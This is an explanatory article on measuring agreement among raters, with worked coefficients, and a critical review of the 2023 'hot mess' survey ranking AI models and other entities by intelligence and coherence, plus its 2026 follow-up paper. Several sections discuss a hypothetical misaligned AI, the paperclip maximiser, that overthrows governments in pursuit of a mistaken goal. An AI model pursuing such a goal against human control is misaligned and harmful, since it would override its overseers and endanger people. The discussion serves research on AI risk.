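# Inter-rater reliability when people rate AI systems and other entities on vague constructs such as coherence

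## What agreement among raters means and how it is computed

Inter-rater reliability is the share of the variation in a set of ratings that comes from differences between the things being rated, rather than from differences between the raters or from error. Doctors estimate it to learn whether two clinicians would read the same scan the same way, and linguists estimate it to learn whether two annotators would give the same sentence the same label. It also matters to some arguments about artificial intelligence, because researchers sometimes ask people to rate how intelligent, agentic or coherent AI systems are, often alongside animals, humans and organisations, and draw conclusions from the average ratings.

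In this kind of rating study, a researcher chooses a property and a list of entities, which may be AI models, animals, people, organisations or texts. Each rater then scores every entity on a scale or ranks the entities from least to most of that property. Raters are usually people, but language models can also be raters. The result is a table with a row for each rater and a column for each entity.

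Intelligence and coherence are constructs, which means that people cannot observe them directly and have to infer them from something else, such as behaviour or test results. Coherence is roughly how far everything an entity does serves one consistent set of goals, but even this definition leaves a rater with a lot to decide. No instrument can settle which rater was right, as a scale could for weight. Agreement among raters matters so much because their ratings can only be compared with each other.

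### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement is how close different raters' scores for the same entity are to each other. *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals*, a review of how clinicians read fetal heart traces, distinguishes agreement, which concerns the size of the gaps between scores, from reliability, which is a proportion of variation. Suppose two raters never differ by more than one point on a ten-point scale. If the entities range from a thermostat to a human being, one-point gaps are small compared with the differences between the entities, and reliability is high. If the entities are five near-identical versions of one chatbot, all of which deserve about a 7, the one-point gaps make up nearly all the variation, and reliability is close to zero even though the raters agree just as well.

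Raters can also rank entities in the same order while giving them different scores. For example, one rater might give five entities 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of ten, while a more generous rater gives them 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The raters give every entity different scores but rank all five identically. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, describes a judge who awards 4s and 5s where another gives 2s and 3s, although both rank the AI models identically. Whether this counts as disagreement depends on what the researcher wants to claim. The difference in scores doesn't weaken the claim that the dog is more intelligent than the ant, but it considerably weakens the claim that the dog scores above 5.

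Ratings are valid if they measure the construct the researcher says they measure, and agreement among raters does not guarantee this. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. Similarly, suppose three people are asked to rank some entities by intelligence, and each of them lazily lists the entities in alphabetical order. Their agreement is perfect, but the rankings have nothing to do with intelligence. Realistic cases are harder to spot. Language models that judge pairs of answers can favour whichever answer comes first, and Stanford AIMS Lab points out that two judges may share this bias, so high agreement between them does not show that their judgments are valid.

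Reliability is necessary for validity, because a procedure that yields a different result each time someone applies it to the same entity cannot be measuring that entity. But reliability is not sufficient for validity. The coefficients that follow all concern agreement or reliability, so even a high value does not show that the ratings are valid.

### Two raters: Spearman's rank correlation

Most of the arithmetic uses a small example with invented data. Three raters, A, B and C, each rank five entities from 1 (least) to 5 (most), first for intelligence and then for coherence. The same people rate both properties to keep the example short, but a real study might well use separate groups.

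| Entity | Intelligence: A | B | C | Coherence: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Ant | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Dog | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Language model | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Corporation | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

For two raters and a list in rank order, the usual coefficient is Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation applied to ranks instead of raw scores, as *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on the reliability of language models as judges, puts it. When no two entities tie, it has a convenient form. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of entity $i$, and $n$ the number of entities:

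$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0.

On intelligence, A and B rank only the dog and the language model differently, each by one place. The squared differences sum to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. For A and C, $\rho$ is also 0.9. B and C disagree slightly more, with squared differences of 1, 4 and 1, which gives $\rho = 0.7$. The average over the three pairs is 0.83.

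On coherence, A and C correlate at 0.9. B's order is nearly the reverse of theirs, so B correlates at −0.9 with A and −0.8 with C. The average of the three correlations is −0.27.

Spearman's coefficient suits any case where only the order of the scores matters. It ignores their level, so the generous and the strict rater from the earlier example get a perfect 1, and a researcher who cares about the level needs a different measure. It also compares only two raters at a time. Sixty raters form 1,770 pairs, which is too many correlations to read individually.

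### Several raters who rank the same list: Kendall's W

Kendall's W, or the coefficient of concordance, expresses the agreement among any number of rankings as a number between 0 and 1. It adds up the ranks that each entity received and measures how far apart the totals are. *How should we aggregate ratings?* (2024) compares disagreement among raters to destructive interference between waves, because high ranks from some people cancel low ranks from others and the totals bunch together in the middle. When all raters agree, the totals are spread as widely as possible.

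Let $m$ be the number of raters, $n$ the number of entities, $R_i$ the total of the ranks of entity $i$, and $\bar R$ the mean of those totals. Then

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar R)^2, \qquad W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

In the invented data, the ranks from each rater sum to 15, so the totals sum to 45 and their mean is 9.

| Entity | Intelligence total | Squared distance from 9 | Coherence total | Squared distance from 9 |
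|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 3 | 36 | 11 | 4 |
| Ant | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Dog | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Language model | 12 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Corporation | 14 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| $S$ | | 80 | | 14 |

For intelligence, $W = 12 \times 80 / (9 \times 120) = 960/1080 = 0.89$. For coherence, $W = 12 \times 14 / 1080 = 0.16$. $W$ is the observed $S$ as a fraction of the maximum possible $S$. If three raters agreed fully about five entities, the totals would be 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, and $S$ would be 90. The fraction is therefore 80/90 for intelligence and 14/90 for coherence.

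W is easy to misread as a correlation. Real Statistics, a tutorial site, warns against this and gives the conversion, which SPSS Tutorials also prints. The average Spearman correlation over all pairs of raters is

$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

With $m = 3$, a W of 0.89 converts to a $\bar\rho$ of 0.83 and a W of 0.16 to −0.27, which matches the pair-by-pair calculation. The conversion matters most when there are few raters. When $\bar\rho$ is zero, W is $1/m$, so three people who rank at random will produce a W of about 0.33 on average. The 0.16 for coherence is lower than random ranking would typically give.

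*A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) reports W for five evaluators who compared counter-narratives, which are replies meant to rebut a claim. W was about 0.38 for persuasiveness and emotional engagement, and 0.24 for shareability. The chance level for five raters is 0.20. With the conversion, the two figures become average correlations of roughly 0.23 and 0.05, so the evaluators' rankings for shareability were nearly unrelated. The paper argues that its values are lower bounds, because each evaluator saw each text only two or three times and such sparse data lowers ranking correlations. That seems fair, but it doesn't establish how much higher the true figures are.

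A researcher can use a chi-squared test or a simulation to check whether a given W is higher than chance would produce. Real Statistics gives the chi-squared statistic as $m(n-1)W$, with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, and recommends the test when there are at least five entities or more than fifteen raters. The invented intelligence ranks give 10.7 and a p-value of about 0.03; the coherence ranks give 1.9 and a p-value of about 0.76. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses simulation, with six neural-network architectures as the "raters" and six families of attack on them as the items. To judge a W of 0.921, it draws six random orders, computes their W, and repeats this a million times to see how often the random W is at least as high.

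Both tests check only whether there is any agreement at all. Because the chi-squared statistic grows with the number of raters, a big enough panel will make almost any W significant. For example, with a hundred raters, five entities and a W of 0.05, the statistic is 20 and the p-value is about 0.0005, but the average correlation between pairs of raters is only 0.04. Similarly, in the counter-narrative results, agreement was higher than a shuffled baseline in eight of nine conditions, but the average correlations were small.

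W is the right measure when several raters each rank the same complete list. Tied entities share the average of the places they would have taken, and a correction to the formula handles lists with many ties. If some raters skipped some entities, Real Statistics suggests either dropping those raters or using another measure.

The main limit of a single number is that it does not show how the raters disagree. In the coherence data, two raters agree almost perfectly and a third reverses their ranking, but three raters who ranked without any pattern could produce the same 0.16. Telling these cases apart requires the pairwise correlations or the raw table. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* also cautions against reading too much into high values, because concordance measures agreement among raters and "not the interest of what they agree on". It therefore does not treat the quantity with the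 highest W as the best one.

### Categories: Cohen's kappa

Raters sometimes sort entities into categories, such as agent or not an agent, or coherent or incoherent. The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of cases that two raters put in the same category, but it can be badly misleading. Artstein gives an example from text annotation in which about 200 of more than 19,000 words belong to the rare type that annotators are looking for. If two annotators each mark 200 words and have none in common, they still agree on about 98% of the text.

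Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement that would have occurred by luck. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* derives it in a few steps. Split the agreements into those due to chance and those due to knowledge. Take the chance agreements out of the count, and take the same number out of the total. What remains is the proportion of the other cases on which the raters agreed:

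$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed proportion of agreement, and $p_e$ is the proportion expected if each rater assigned labels at random with their own overall frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than expected by chance. For Artstein's two annotators (taking the text as exactly 19,000 words), $p_o$ is 0.9789, $p_e$ is 0.9792, and kappa is about −0.01.

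*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a less extreme example. Two observers, Meg and Owen, answer yes or no about ten items and match on six. Meg says yes twice and Owen four times, so by chance they would both say yes in 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 of cases and both say no in 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. That makes $p_e$ 0.56, only slightly below the observed agreement of 0.6, so kappa is 0.04/0.44, or about 0.09.

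Cohen's kappa is for two raters and unordered categories. Fleiss' kappa extends it to any number of raters. When the categories have an order, as on a scale from 1 to 5, unweighted kappa treats a disagreement between 1 and 2 the same as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalises each disagreement according to how far apart the two ratings are.

Kappa works poorly when nearly every answer is the same. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, warns that Fleiss' kappa, the multi-rater version, is unstable on imbalanced data even when observed agreement is high. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 observations from medical records. On one item, their agreement was 97% but Fleiss' kappa was 0.027. Almost all the answers were in one category, so the agreement expected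 by chance was also close to 97%, which left little room for agreement above chance. For several other items, all eight raters gave the same answer for every observation, and kappa could not be computed because the formula divides zero by zero when there is no variation.

Even with 97% agreement, the observations contained too few contrasting cases to show whether the eight raters were good or bad at their job. Critics of Cohen's kappa, including Gwet, have proposed other estimates of chance agreement, and statisticians still argue about which is best. Reporting the raw percentage, the kappa and the frequency of each category together at least lets readers see whether there were enough contrasting cases to judge the raters.

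### Any scale, with gaps: Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores that different raters gave the same entity. $D_e$ is the average disagreement expected if the scores were unrelated to the entities, computed by pooling all the scores and pairing them at random. Meg and Owen disagree on four of ten items, so $D_o$ is 0.4. Their 20 pooled answers contain 14 noes and 6 yeses, and two answers drawn at random from that pool differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442, which is $D_e$. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095, almost the same as kappa.

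Alpha is appealing because it accepts any number of raters and allows missing scores. It also works with different kinds of scale, because the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. For plain categories, the distance is 0 if the scores match and 1 if they differ. For numerical scores, it is the squared difference, so a near miss counts as only a small disagreement. *krippendorffsalpha* (an article on software for the coefficient) shows that, with squared differences, the formula can be derived from the sums of squares that statisticians use to split up variance.

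With squared differences, alpha for the invented rankings is 0.84 for intelligence and −0.18 for coherence. Krippendorff treats 0 to 1 as the meaningful range for reliability and attributes values below zero to sampling error or systematic disagreement. Systematic disagreement fits the coherence rankings, where rater B reversed the other two raters' order.

Alpha also depends on the choice of distance, so a report that gives alpha without the distance is incomplete. Krippendorff computes alpha under several distances for one table of four observers and twelve units, with seven of the 48 scores missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the scores are treated as categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers and 0.797 if they are treated as quantities with a true zero.

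Alpha also falls when one rater gives consistently higher scores than another. For the two raters who gave 1 to 5 and 4 to 8, the scores for the same entity always differ by 3, so the mean squared difference, $D_o$, is 9. The squared difference between two scores drawn at random from the pool averages 9.44. Alpha is therefore about 0.05, even though the two raters ranked the entities identically.

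### Numerical scores: the intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, comes closest to the definition of reliability as a share of variation, because it is such a share. Suppose that each score is the sum of a general mean, something due to the entity, something due to the rater (a generous or a strict hand), and a remainder that covers both chance and a particular rater's quirks about a particular entity. Each part has a variance: $\sigma_E^2$ for entities, $\sigma_R^2$ for raters and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ for the remainder. For a single rater,

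$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_R^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

This is the absolute-agreement version, which counts differences in raters' generosity as error. The consistency version omits $\sigma_R^2$ from the denominator and is for researchers who care only whether raters separate the entities in the same way. With the scores of 1 to 5 and 4 to 8, the entity variance is 2.5, the rater variance is 4.5 and there is no remainder, so consistency is a perfect 1 and absolute agreement is 2.5/7, or 0.36.

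Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend that researchers compute all the single-score versions of the coefficient instead of choosing one in advance. If the values are nearly equal, there is no systematic bias between raters. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, there is systematic bias, and the simplest version, which makes no separate allowance for raters, becomes misleading.

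A different choice has a much larger effect on the number that a paper prints. The formula above is for the score of one rater. The average score from $k$ raters is steadier, since individual generosity and error partly cancel, and its reliability is

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_E^2 + (\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)/k}$$

As $k$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, and the coefficient approaches 1 provided that the raters share any signal at all. In one group in *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 people rated six items for accuracy. The coefficient was 0.31 for one rater and 0.99 for the average of all 265. (The paper uses absolute agreement for the single rater and consistency for the average, but its variance figures give a single-rater consistency of 0.39, so nearly all of the increase comes from the number of raters.) In *SUST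 Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, where listeners judged emotion in recorded speech, the coefficient was also 0.99 for the average, although it was much higher for one rater, at 0.751.

Both figures are correct. The single-rater value describes how well one person's score separates the entities, and the other describes how closely the averages would repeat with a new panel of the same size and kind. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* cites Koo and Li's guideline that a report should state the statistical model, whether the value is for one rating or a mean, whether it is for consistency or absolute agreement, and a confidence interval. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether a value of 0.99 reflects close agreement or a large panel.

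The single-rater consistency ICC always equals the average Spearman correlation when ranks are untied, so for the invented rankings it is 0.83 for intelligence and −0.27 for coherence. The ICC for the average of the three raters is 0.94 for intelligence. The same calculation gives no meaningful value for coherence, because the estimate of $\sigma_E^2$ is negative and a variance cannot be. A negative estimate is usually interpreted to mean that the data show no detectable agreement among the raters about how the entities differ.

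Because the ICC is the ratio of entity variance to total variance, its value depends on which entities are on the list as well as on the raters. If rater and error variance total 1, a varied list with an entity variance of 9 gives an ICC of 0.9, while a narrow list with an entity variance of 0.25 gives 0.2, even though the raters are equally careful. The rank coefficients have the same weakness. All three invented raters put the thermostat last for intelligence and the ant just above it, and both were easy to place. Without those two, rater A ranks the dog, the language model and the corporation 1, 2 and 3; B ranks them 2, 1 and 3; and C ranks them 1, 3 and 2. W falls from 0.89 to 0.44 and the average correlation falls from 0.83 to 0.17, so most of the apparent consensus about intelligence came from the two easy cases.

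## The 2023 survey that ranked 60 entities by intelligence and coherence

In March 2023, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published a blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, built around a survey. Five people ranked 60 entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The list mixed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, and Sohl-Dickstein concluded that one much-discussed kind of AI catastrophe is less likely than its popularity suggests. He also reported that the coherence raters disagreed widely.

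### The hypothesis

The catastrophe begins with an AI system that is far more intelligent than any human and has a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended. In the standard example, the owner of a paperclip company tells a powerful AI to maximise production, and the AI overthrows governments and covers the Earth in factories because that yields the most paperclips. To do this, the AI must be highly intelligent and also stick to its one goal through every intermediate step. Sohl-Dickstein calls this second requirement supercoherence, meaning behaviour much more coherent than that of any human or human institution, and he thinks most work on the risk assumes it.

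He had guessed the opposite: "The more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be." He calls this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He argues that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they change their goals and sabotage themselves. Language models that misbehave are almost never pursuing another clear goal, and small changes to the prompt or the random seed can change what they do. He also expects that as systems become more intelligent, and therefore more complex, it will get harder to make them serve only one goal.

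To test the hypothesis, Sohl-Dickstein needed to compare the intelligence and coherence of very different things, and neither property has an accepted objective measure. He considered this tolerable because the argument he wanted to test uses the same vague words. If the argument relies on an everyday notion of coherence, people's everyday judgements of coherence are relevant to it. This is a fair defence, but it only works if the raters understand the word as the argument does. A rater who takes coherence to mean predictability, for example, provides little evidence about whether a superintelligent AI would pursue a single goal.

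### Who made the lists and who ranked them

Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people from his peer group and gave them their tasks by email or chat.

| People | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 | List well-known machine learning models of diverse capability |
| 1 | List diverse non-human organisms |
| 1 | List well-known humans of diverse intelligence |
| 1 | List diverse human institutions, such as corporations, governments and non-profits |
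| 5 | Rank all 60 entities by intelligence |
| 6 | Rank all 60 entities by coherence |

The tasks add up to 15 because the person who listed the organisms also ranked the entities by intelligence. All 14 participants had a PhD or were working towards one, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or, most often, both. They knew Sohl-Dickstein personally and had volunteered, so he expected them to take care. He also hoped they were unusually well qualified to judge AI models and biological intelligence. That seems plausible, but their training gives them no obvious advantage in judging how consistently a government or a charity pursues its goals.

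The list of humans covers only part of the range. The person who wrote it was uncomfortable naming people whom others regard as unusually stupid, so it runs from roughly median intelligence upwards. Sohl-Dickstein promised the raters that he would not name the ranked humans, to encourage honest answers, and they appear in the plots as anonymous points. (He does disclose that one of the points is Elon Musk.)

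### The two questions

The intelligence raters answered "How intelligent is this entity?", with a note that the question "is about capability" and "explicitly not about competence". They were to ignore, as far as possible, "how effective the entity is at utilizing its intelligence", so a brilliant person who gets nothing done should rank high.

The coherence question was longer. Sohl-Dickstein told raters that it was one question, which he would phrase in several ways to reduce ambiguity:

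- How well can one explain the entity's behaviour as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function"?
- How closely does the behaviour fit "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals"?
- How far is the entity "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome according to how much an agent wants it. For machine learning models, raters also received a note to consider how a model behaves on the tasks people use it for, not what happens during training.

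The intelligence question is about one property and explicitly excludes a related one. The coherence question uses three phrasings as if they were equivalent, although an entity could do well on one and badly on another. Each rater had to decide alone how much weight to give each phrasing, so the extra wording may have increased the ambiguity it was meant to reduce.

Both groups received the same message, with instructions to sort the entities from low to high without overthinking it. If they were unsure where something belonged, they were to put it somewhere and move on. According to the message, the task required them to "compare incomparables" and make many "impossible ordering choices". Letting raters guess saved busy volunteers time, but guesses lower agreement. This cannot by itself explain why agreement was so much lower for coherence, because the intelligence raters were also allowed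 to guess.

### The precautions

Sohl-Dickstein took several steps to keep his own views, and the raters' views about AI risk, out of the results. He did not tell anyone the hypothesis, and he had other people choose the entities so that he could not pick ones that suited him. Each rater received the list in a different random order. Someone who sorts a long list in a hurry may leave many items near their starting positions, so a shared starting order could produce agreement unrelated to the entities.

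No rater ranked the entities by both properties, and the covering message asked raters not to share their question for the time being. A rater who did both rankings might have made them fit a theory about how intelligence and coherence are related. Using separate groups prevents one person's theory from creating the correlation directly, but a belief shared by both groups could still create it, for instance if the coherence raters assumed that simple creatures have simple goals.

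These are good precautions for an informal study. The hypothesis may have been easier to guess than Sohl-Dickstein intended, because the raters knew the field and "utility function" is a familiar phrase in arguments about AI risk. But guessing it would have biased the results only if it changed where people placed the entities, and I see no sign of that in the post.

### Results within and between categories

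For each entity, Sohl-Dickstein averaged the ranks from the five intelligence raters and, separately, those from the six coherence raters. He also computed the standard error of each average, which estimates how much the average would vary between samples of raters. He then plotted average coherence against average intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein plotted living creatures (humans included), human organisations and machine learning models separately. In all three groups, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The text of the post gives no correlation coefficients. Sohl-Dickstein considers the pattern robust to the disagreement among raters because the error bars are smaller than the effect.

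A combined plot of all the categories is harder to interpret because the categories are offset from one another, although coherence still falls as intelligence rises within each one. At the same estimated intelligence, the raters judged machine learning models to be far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein considers humans horribly incoherent, so he regards it as a poor result for a much less intelligent AI model to be about as incoherent as a human. He speculates that evolution explains the difference between models and living creatures, because greater intelligence persists in a species only if individuals use it to increase their fitness. He adds that evolution does not necessarily select for coherence.

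He offers two explanations for the position of the organisations. Corporations may really be smarter or more coherent than individuals, because their internal rules direct many people towards one goal. If so, he suggests, AI developers might do better to build frameworks in which many models work together than to make single models more powerful. Alternatively, the offsets may be an artefact of raters not knowing how to compare such different things. At least one rater had no other way to compare them, and put every organisation above every individual human for intelligence because organisations consist of humans.

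The second explanation deserves a lot of weight because there were so few raters. If one of five raters moves all the organisations up by 20 places, their average intelligence rank rises by four places because of one person's rule of thumb. Moving a whole category up or down doesn't affect the separate plots, because Sohl-Dickstein recomputed the ranks within each category for those. The downward slopes within categories are therefore better evidence than the gaps between categories.

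### Agreement among the raters

Sohl-Dickstein computed the rank correlation between each pair of raters. The intelligence raters ranked the entities similarly, even when comparing entities from different categories, but the coherence raters often ranked them quite differently. In a heading in the post, Sohl-Dickstein describes the coherence judgements as differing "wildly".

The post shows these correlations in a figure but doesn't state their values in the text, and it doesn't report Kendall's W or any other overall coefficient. Sohl-Dickstein did link to the anonymised rankings and his analysis notebook so that others could check and reuse them. The missing numbers matter because "wildly" could describe quite different levels of disagreement. For example, if the average correlation between coherence raters were 0.4, the average of six rankings would have a reliability of 0.8, which is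 respectable. If the average correlation were 0.1, the reliability would be only 0.4.

The way the entities were chosen may explain part of the difference in reliability between the two properties. Sohl-Dickstein asked for AI models "of diverse capability" and humans "of diverse intelligence", but nobody chose entities for their diversity in coherence. The 60 entities may therefore have differed more in intelligence than in coherence, and a narrower spread lowers reliability. This cannot fully explain the difference if some raters put entities near the top that others put near the bottom, but it makes the two properties harder to compare.

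### The fictional characters

The person who listed the humans included some fictional characters. Before anyone sorted the list, Sohl-Dickstein told that person he would analyse the fictional characters separately, because invented people might not show the same correlations between traits as real people. He left them out of the published results.

He found overwhelming noise, not the clear but unrealistic pattern he had feared. Some raters grouped the fictional characters with humans, while others gave them the lowest possible intelligence or grouped them with organisations. He concluded that the rankings were not interpretable. He does not say in the post who the characters were or whether they count towards the 60 entities. Raters could disagree in this way if, for example, one treated Sherlock Holmes as a brilliant detective and another reasoned that someone who doesn't exist has no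 intelligence.

The small result for fictional characters complicates the finding that people agree about intelligence. Raters agreed about real creatures, organisations and models, but not when they had to decide for themselves how the question applied to an odd case. Sohl-Dickstein set aside the fictional characters' rankings as uninterpretable because raters disagreed so much, yet he averaged and interpreted the coherence rankings, which also showed wide disagreement. Raters may well have disagreed much more about the fictional characters, but the post gives no figures to compare the two.

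### What Sohl-Dickstein concluded, and his caveats

Sohl-Dickstein took the results as a reason to worry less about an existential catastrophe from errors in an AI's goals. He expects misaligned AI to behave inconsistently more often than it relentlessly pursues the wrong goal, and he expects the consequences to be closer to industrial accidents or misinformation. He also expects incoherence to be visible at every stage of development, whereas a supercoherent AI might seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with human interests. He still considers alignment research important.

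He calls the survey a pilot experiment whose results are "suggestive rather than definitive", because it combines the subjective judgements of a small group with similar backgrounds. He says his definitions are both complicated and imprecise, which he considers a bad combination, and he lists ways to improve the study, starting with more precise definitions.

His most damaging caveat is that the large disagreement about coherence "should make us suspicious of exactly what we are measuring" with that question. Raters may have understood the question differently from one another, or in a way that has little to do with the argument about superintelligence. People find it harder to grasp what a more intelligent creature is trying to do, so its sensible actions may look incoherent to them. In his example, crows might be just as coherent as sea anemones, but humans understand fewer of a crow's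 actions. A bias like this would produce the downward slope even if intelligence and coherence were unrelated. Adding more raters would not remove it, because it would shift all their ratings in the same direction.

Sohl-Dickstein also considers how the conclusion could fail even if the rankings are accurate. Sufficiently intelligent entities might use their intelligence to make themselves more coherent, which would reverse the trend. He wonders whether humans already do this when they form organisations with a mission. He would treat it as a warning sign if intelligence and coherence began to rise together.

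Entities might also become less coherent and more effective at the same time. He suggests that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. With invented numbers, an entity with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 8. An entity with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% of it coherently has an effective capability of 30, which makes it nearly four times as effective despite being much less coherent.

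The survey cannot rule this out, because raters were instructed to ignore how effectively an entity uses its intelligence when rating how intelligent it is. That instruction helps separate intelligence from coherence, but it also excludes effective capability, which matters most for the argument about catastrophe. An AI needs enough effective capability to do harm, and it could have that with a modest coherence rank.

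### The survey in the 2026 paper

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026), with Sohl-Dickstein as last author, revisited the survey and tested the hypothesis on AI models. It measured the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance between repeated attempts rather than consistent bias. The current version of the paper calls this fraction error-incoherence. The idea comes from a footnote in the 2023 post that restated the hot mess theory in terms of bias and variance.

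The paper presents the survey in the middle panel of a three-panel figure on whether larger and more intelligent systems are more incoherent. The other two panels show experimental results for language models of different sizes and for small models trained to imitate an optimisation procedure. An appendix repeats the survey's design and the wording of both questions, and separate plots show the same trend for biological creatures, AI models and organisations.

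To fit the survey into this framework, Hägele and colleagues inverted the coherence ranks, so that the entity ranked most coherent became the least incoherent. Reversing every rater's order changes the sign of the correlation with intelligence but does not affect the agreement among raters.

The appendix's label for the inverted ranks, error-incoherence, is harder to defend because no rater estimated how much of an entity's error comes from variance. The 2023 question did not mention errors or repeated attempts. Hägele and colleagues explain that bias is only defined relative to a target, such as the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. They say that all the tasks they list, including the survey, have well-defined targets. But the survey has no such target for a sea anemone or a corporation, so its ranks cannot be divided into bias and variance.

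The label seems to be a side effect of an otherwise sensible correction. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an online critique, objected that the paper's technical definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. The passages it quotes use "incoherence" where the current version uses "error-incoherence". One of the paper's authors replied that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and promised a revision clarifying that the team had studied only one aspect of it. The narrower term describes the model experiments more accurately but the survey less accurately, because the raters answered a question about the broader notion.

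Neither the current version of the paper nor the accompanying blog post repeats the warning that the coherence raters disagreed. The paper says that the survey used a small group and that the rankings were subjective. It includes standard errors, repeats most of the precautions and refers readers to the original post for details. But it does not mention the gap in agreement between intelligence and coherence, or Sohl-Dickstein's doubts about what the coherence question measured. It also omits the fictional characters and gives the number of subjects as 15, which counts the person with two roles twice.

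In the accompanying blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the raters as "experts" who judged more intelligent AI systems to be less coherent. The raters had relevant research experience, but calling them experts encourages readers to trust their judgements. Readers who haven't seen the finding on agreement cannot know that the raters answered the question quite differently from one another.

The critique also calls the survey's use as a separate line of evidence "unserious". That is harsh, since the survey data are separate from the model experiments and the paper labels them as subjective, but the objection is largely right. Two studies can support each other when they measure the same property in different ways. In the survey, six people judged how well an entity's behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, while the experiments measured how much a model's errors vary between attempts.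 Nobody has shown that an entity that does badly on one measure would also do badly on the other.

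## What raters may mean by coherence

Two careful raters may disagree about how coherent an entity is because they mean different things by "coherent". Sohl-Dickstein considers this a likely cause of the disagreement in his survey. Raters may also disagree because the meaning they share has no sharp boundary, or because they know too little about the entity to apply it. The cause matters because a better definition won't help a rater who doesn't know how sea anemones behave. Each cause also produces a different pattern in the data.

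### Ambiguity, vagueness and lack of evidence

Psychologists who study word meaning call it ambiguity when people apply a word by different criteria, and vagueness when people share the criteria but draw the line in different places. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, illustrate both with sports. In a case of ambiguity, one person thinks hiking is a better example of a sport than darts and another thinks the opposite, perhaps because the first cares about physical effort and the second about rules. In a case of vagueness, two people both go by effort but disagree about whether hiking is strenuous enough to count. *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization* calls ambiguity "criteria differences" and vagueness "degree differences".

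Suppose raters say whether each of several activities is a sport, and all of them judge by physical effort. A single ranking of the activities, from most to least strenuous, then fits everyone's answers. A strict rater accepts only the top few and a lenient one accepts more, but nobody accepts darts and rejects hiking. If some raters judge by rules instead, no single ranking fits everyone, and the raters fall into groups that each have their own ranking.

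Verheyen and Storms built a statistical model on this idea. In its usual logistic form, the probability that rater $c$, who belongs to group $g$, accepts item $i$ is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_g(\beta_{gi}-\theta_c)}}$$

Here $\beta_{gi}$ is how well the item meets the group's criteria, $\theta_c$ is the rater's cut-off, and $\alpha_g$ is how sharply the answers switch from no to yes around that cut-off. Vagueness is variation in $\theta$ between raters, and ambiguity is variation in $\beta$ between groups.

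Verheyen and Storms applied the model to answers from 250 psychology students about eight categories, with 24 items in each, and estimated the groups of students from those answers. For fruits, vegetables and furniture, one group was enough, so different cut-offs could explain the disagreement. Fish, insects, sports and tools needed two groups, and sciences needed three. The two sports groups were almost equal in size and disagreed about whether hiking or darts was more likely to be a sport. For fish, the larger group, with 79% of the students, thought whales were more likely than oysters to be fish, and the smaller group thought the reverse.

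Raters in the coherence survey ranked the entities and, unlike raters in this experiment, did not have to choose a cutoff. In the formula, the order of the items depends only on $\beta$, not on $\theta$. If the six coherence raters had shared their criteria and differed only in strictness, their rankings would have been identical. Vagueness about the cutoff therefore cannot explain why they disagreed so much. At most, it can explain why raters swap neighbours that are almost equally coherent.

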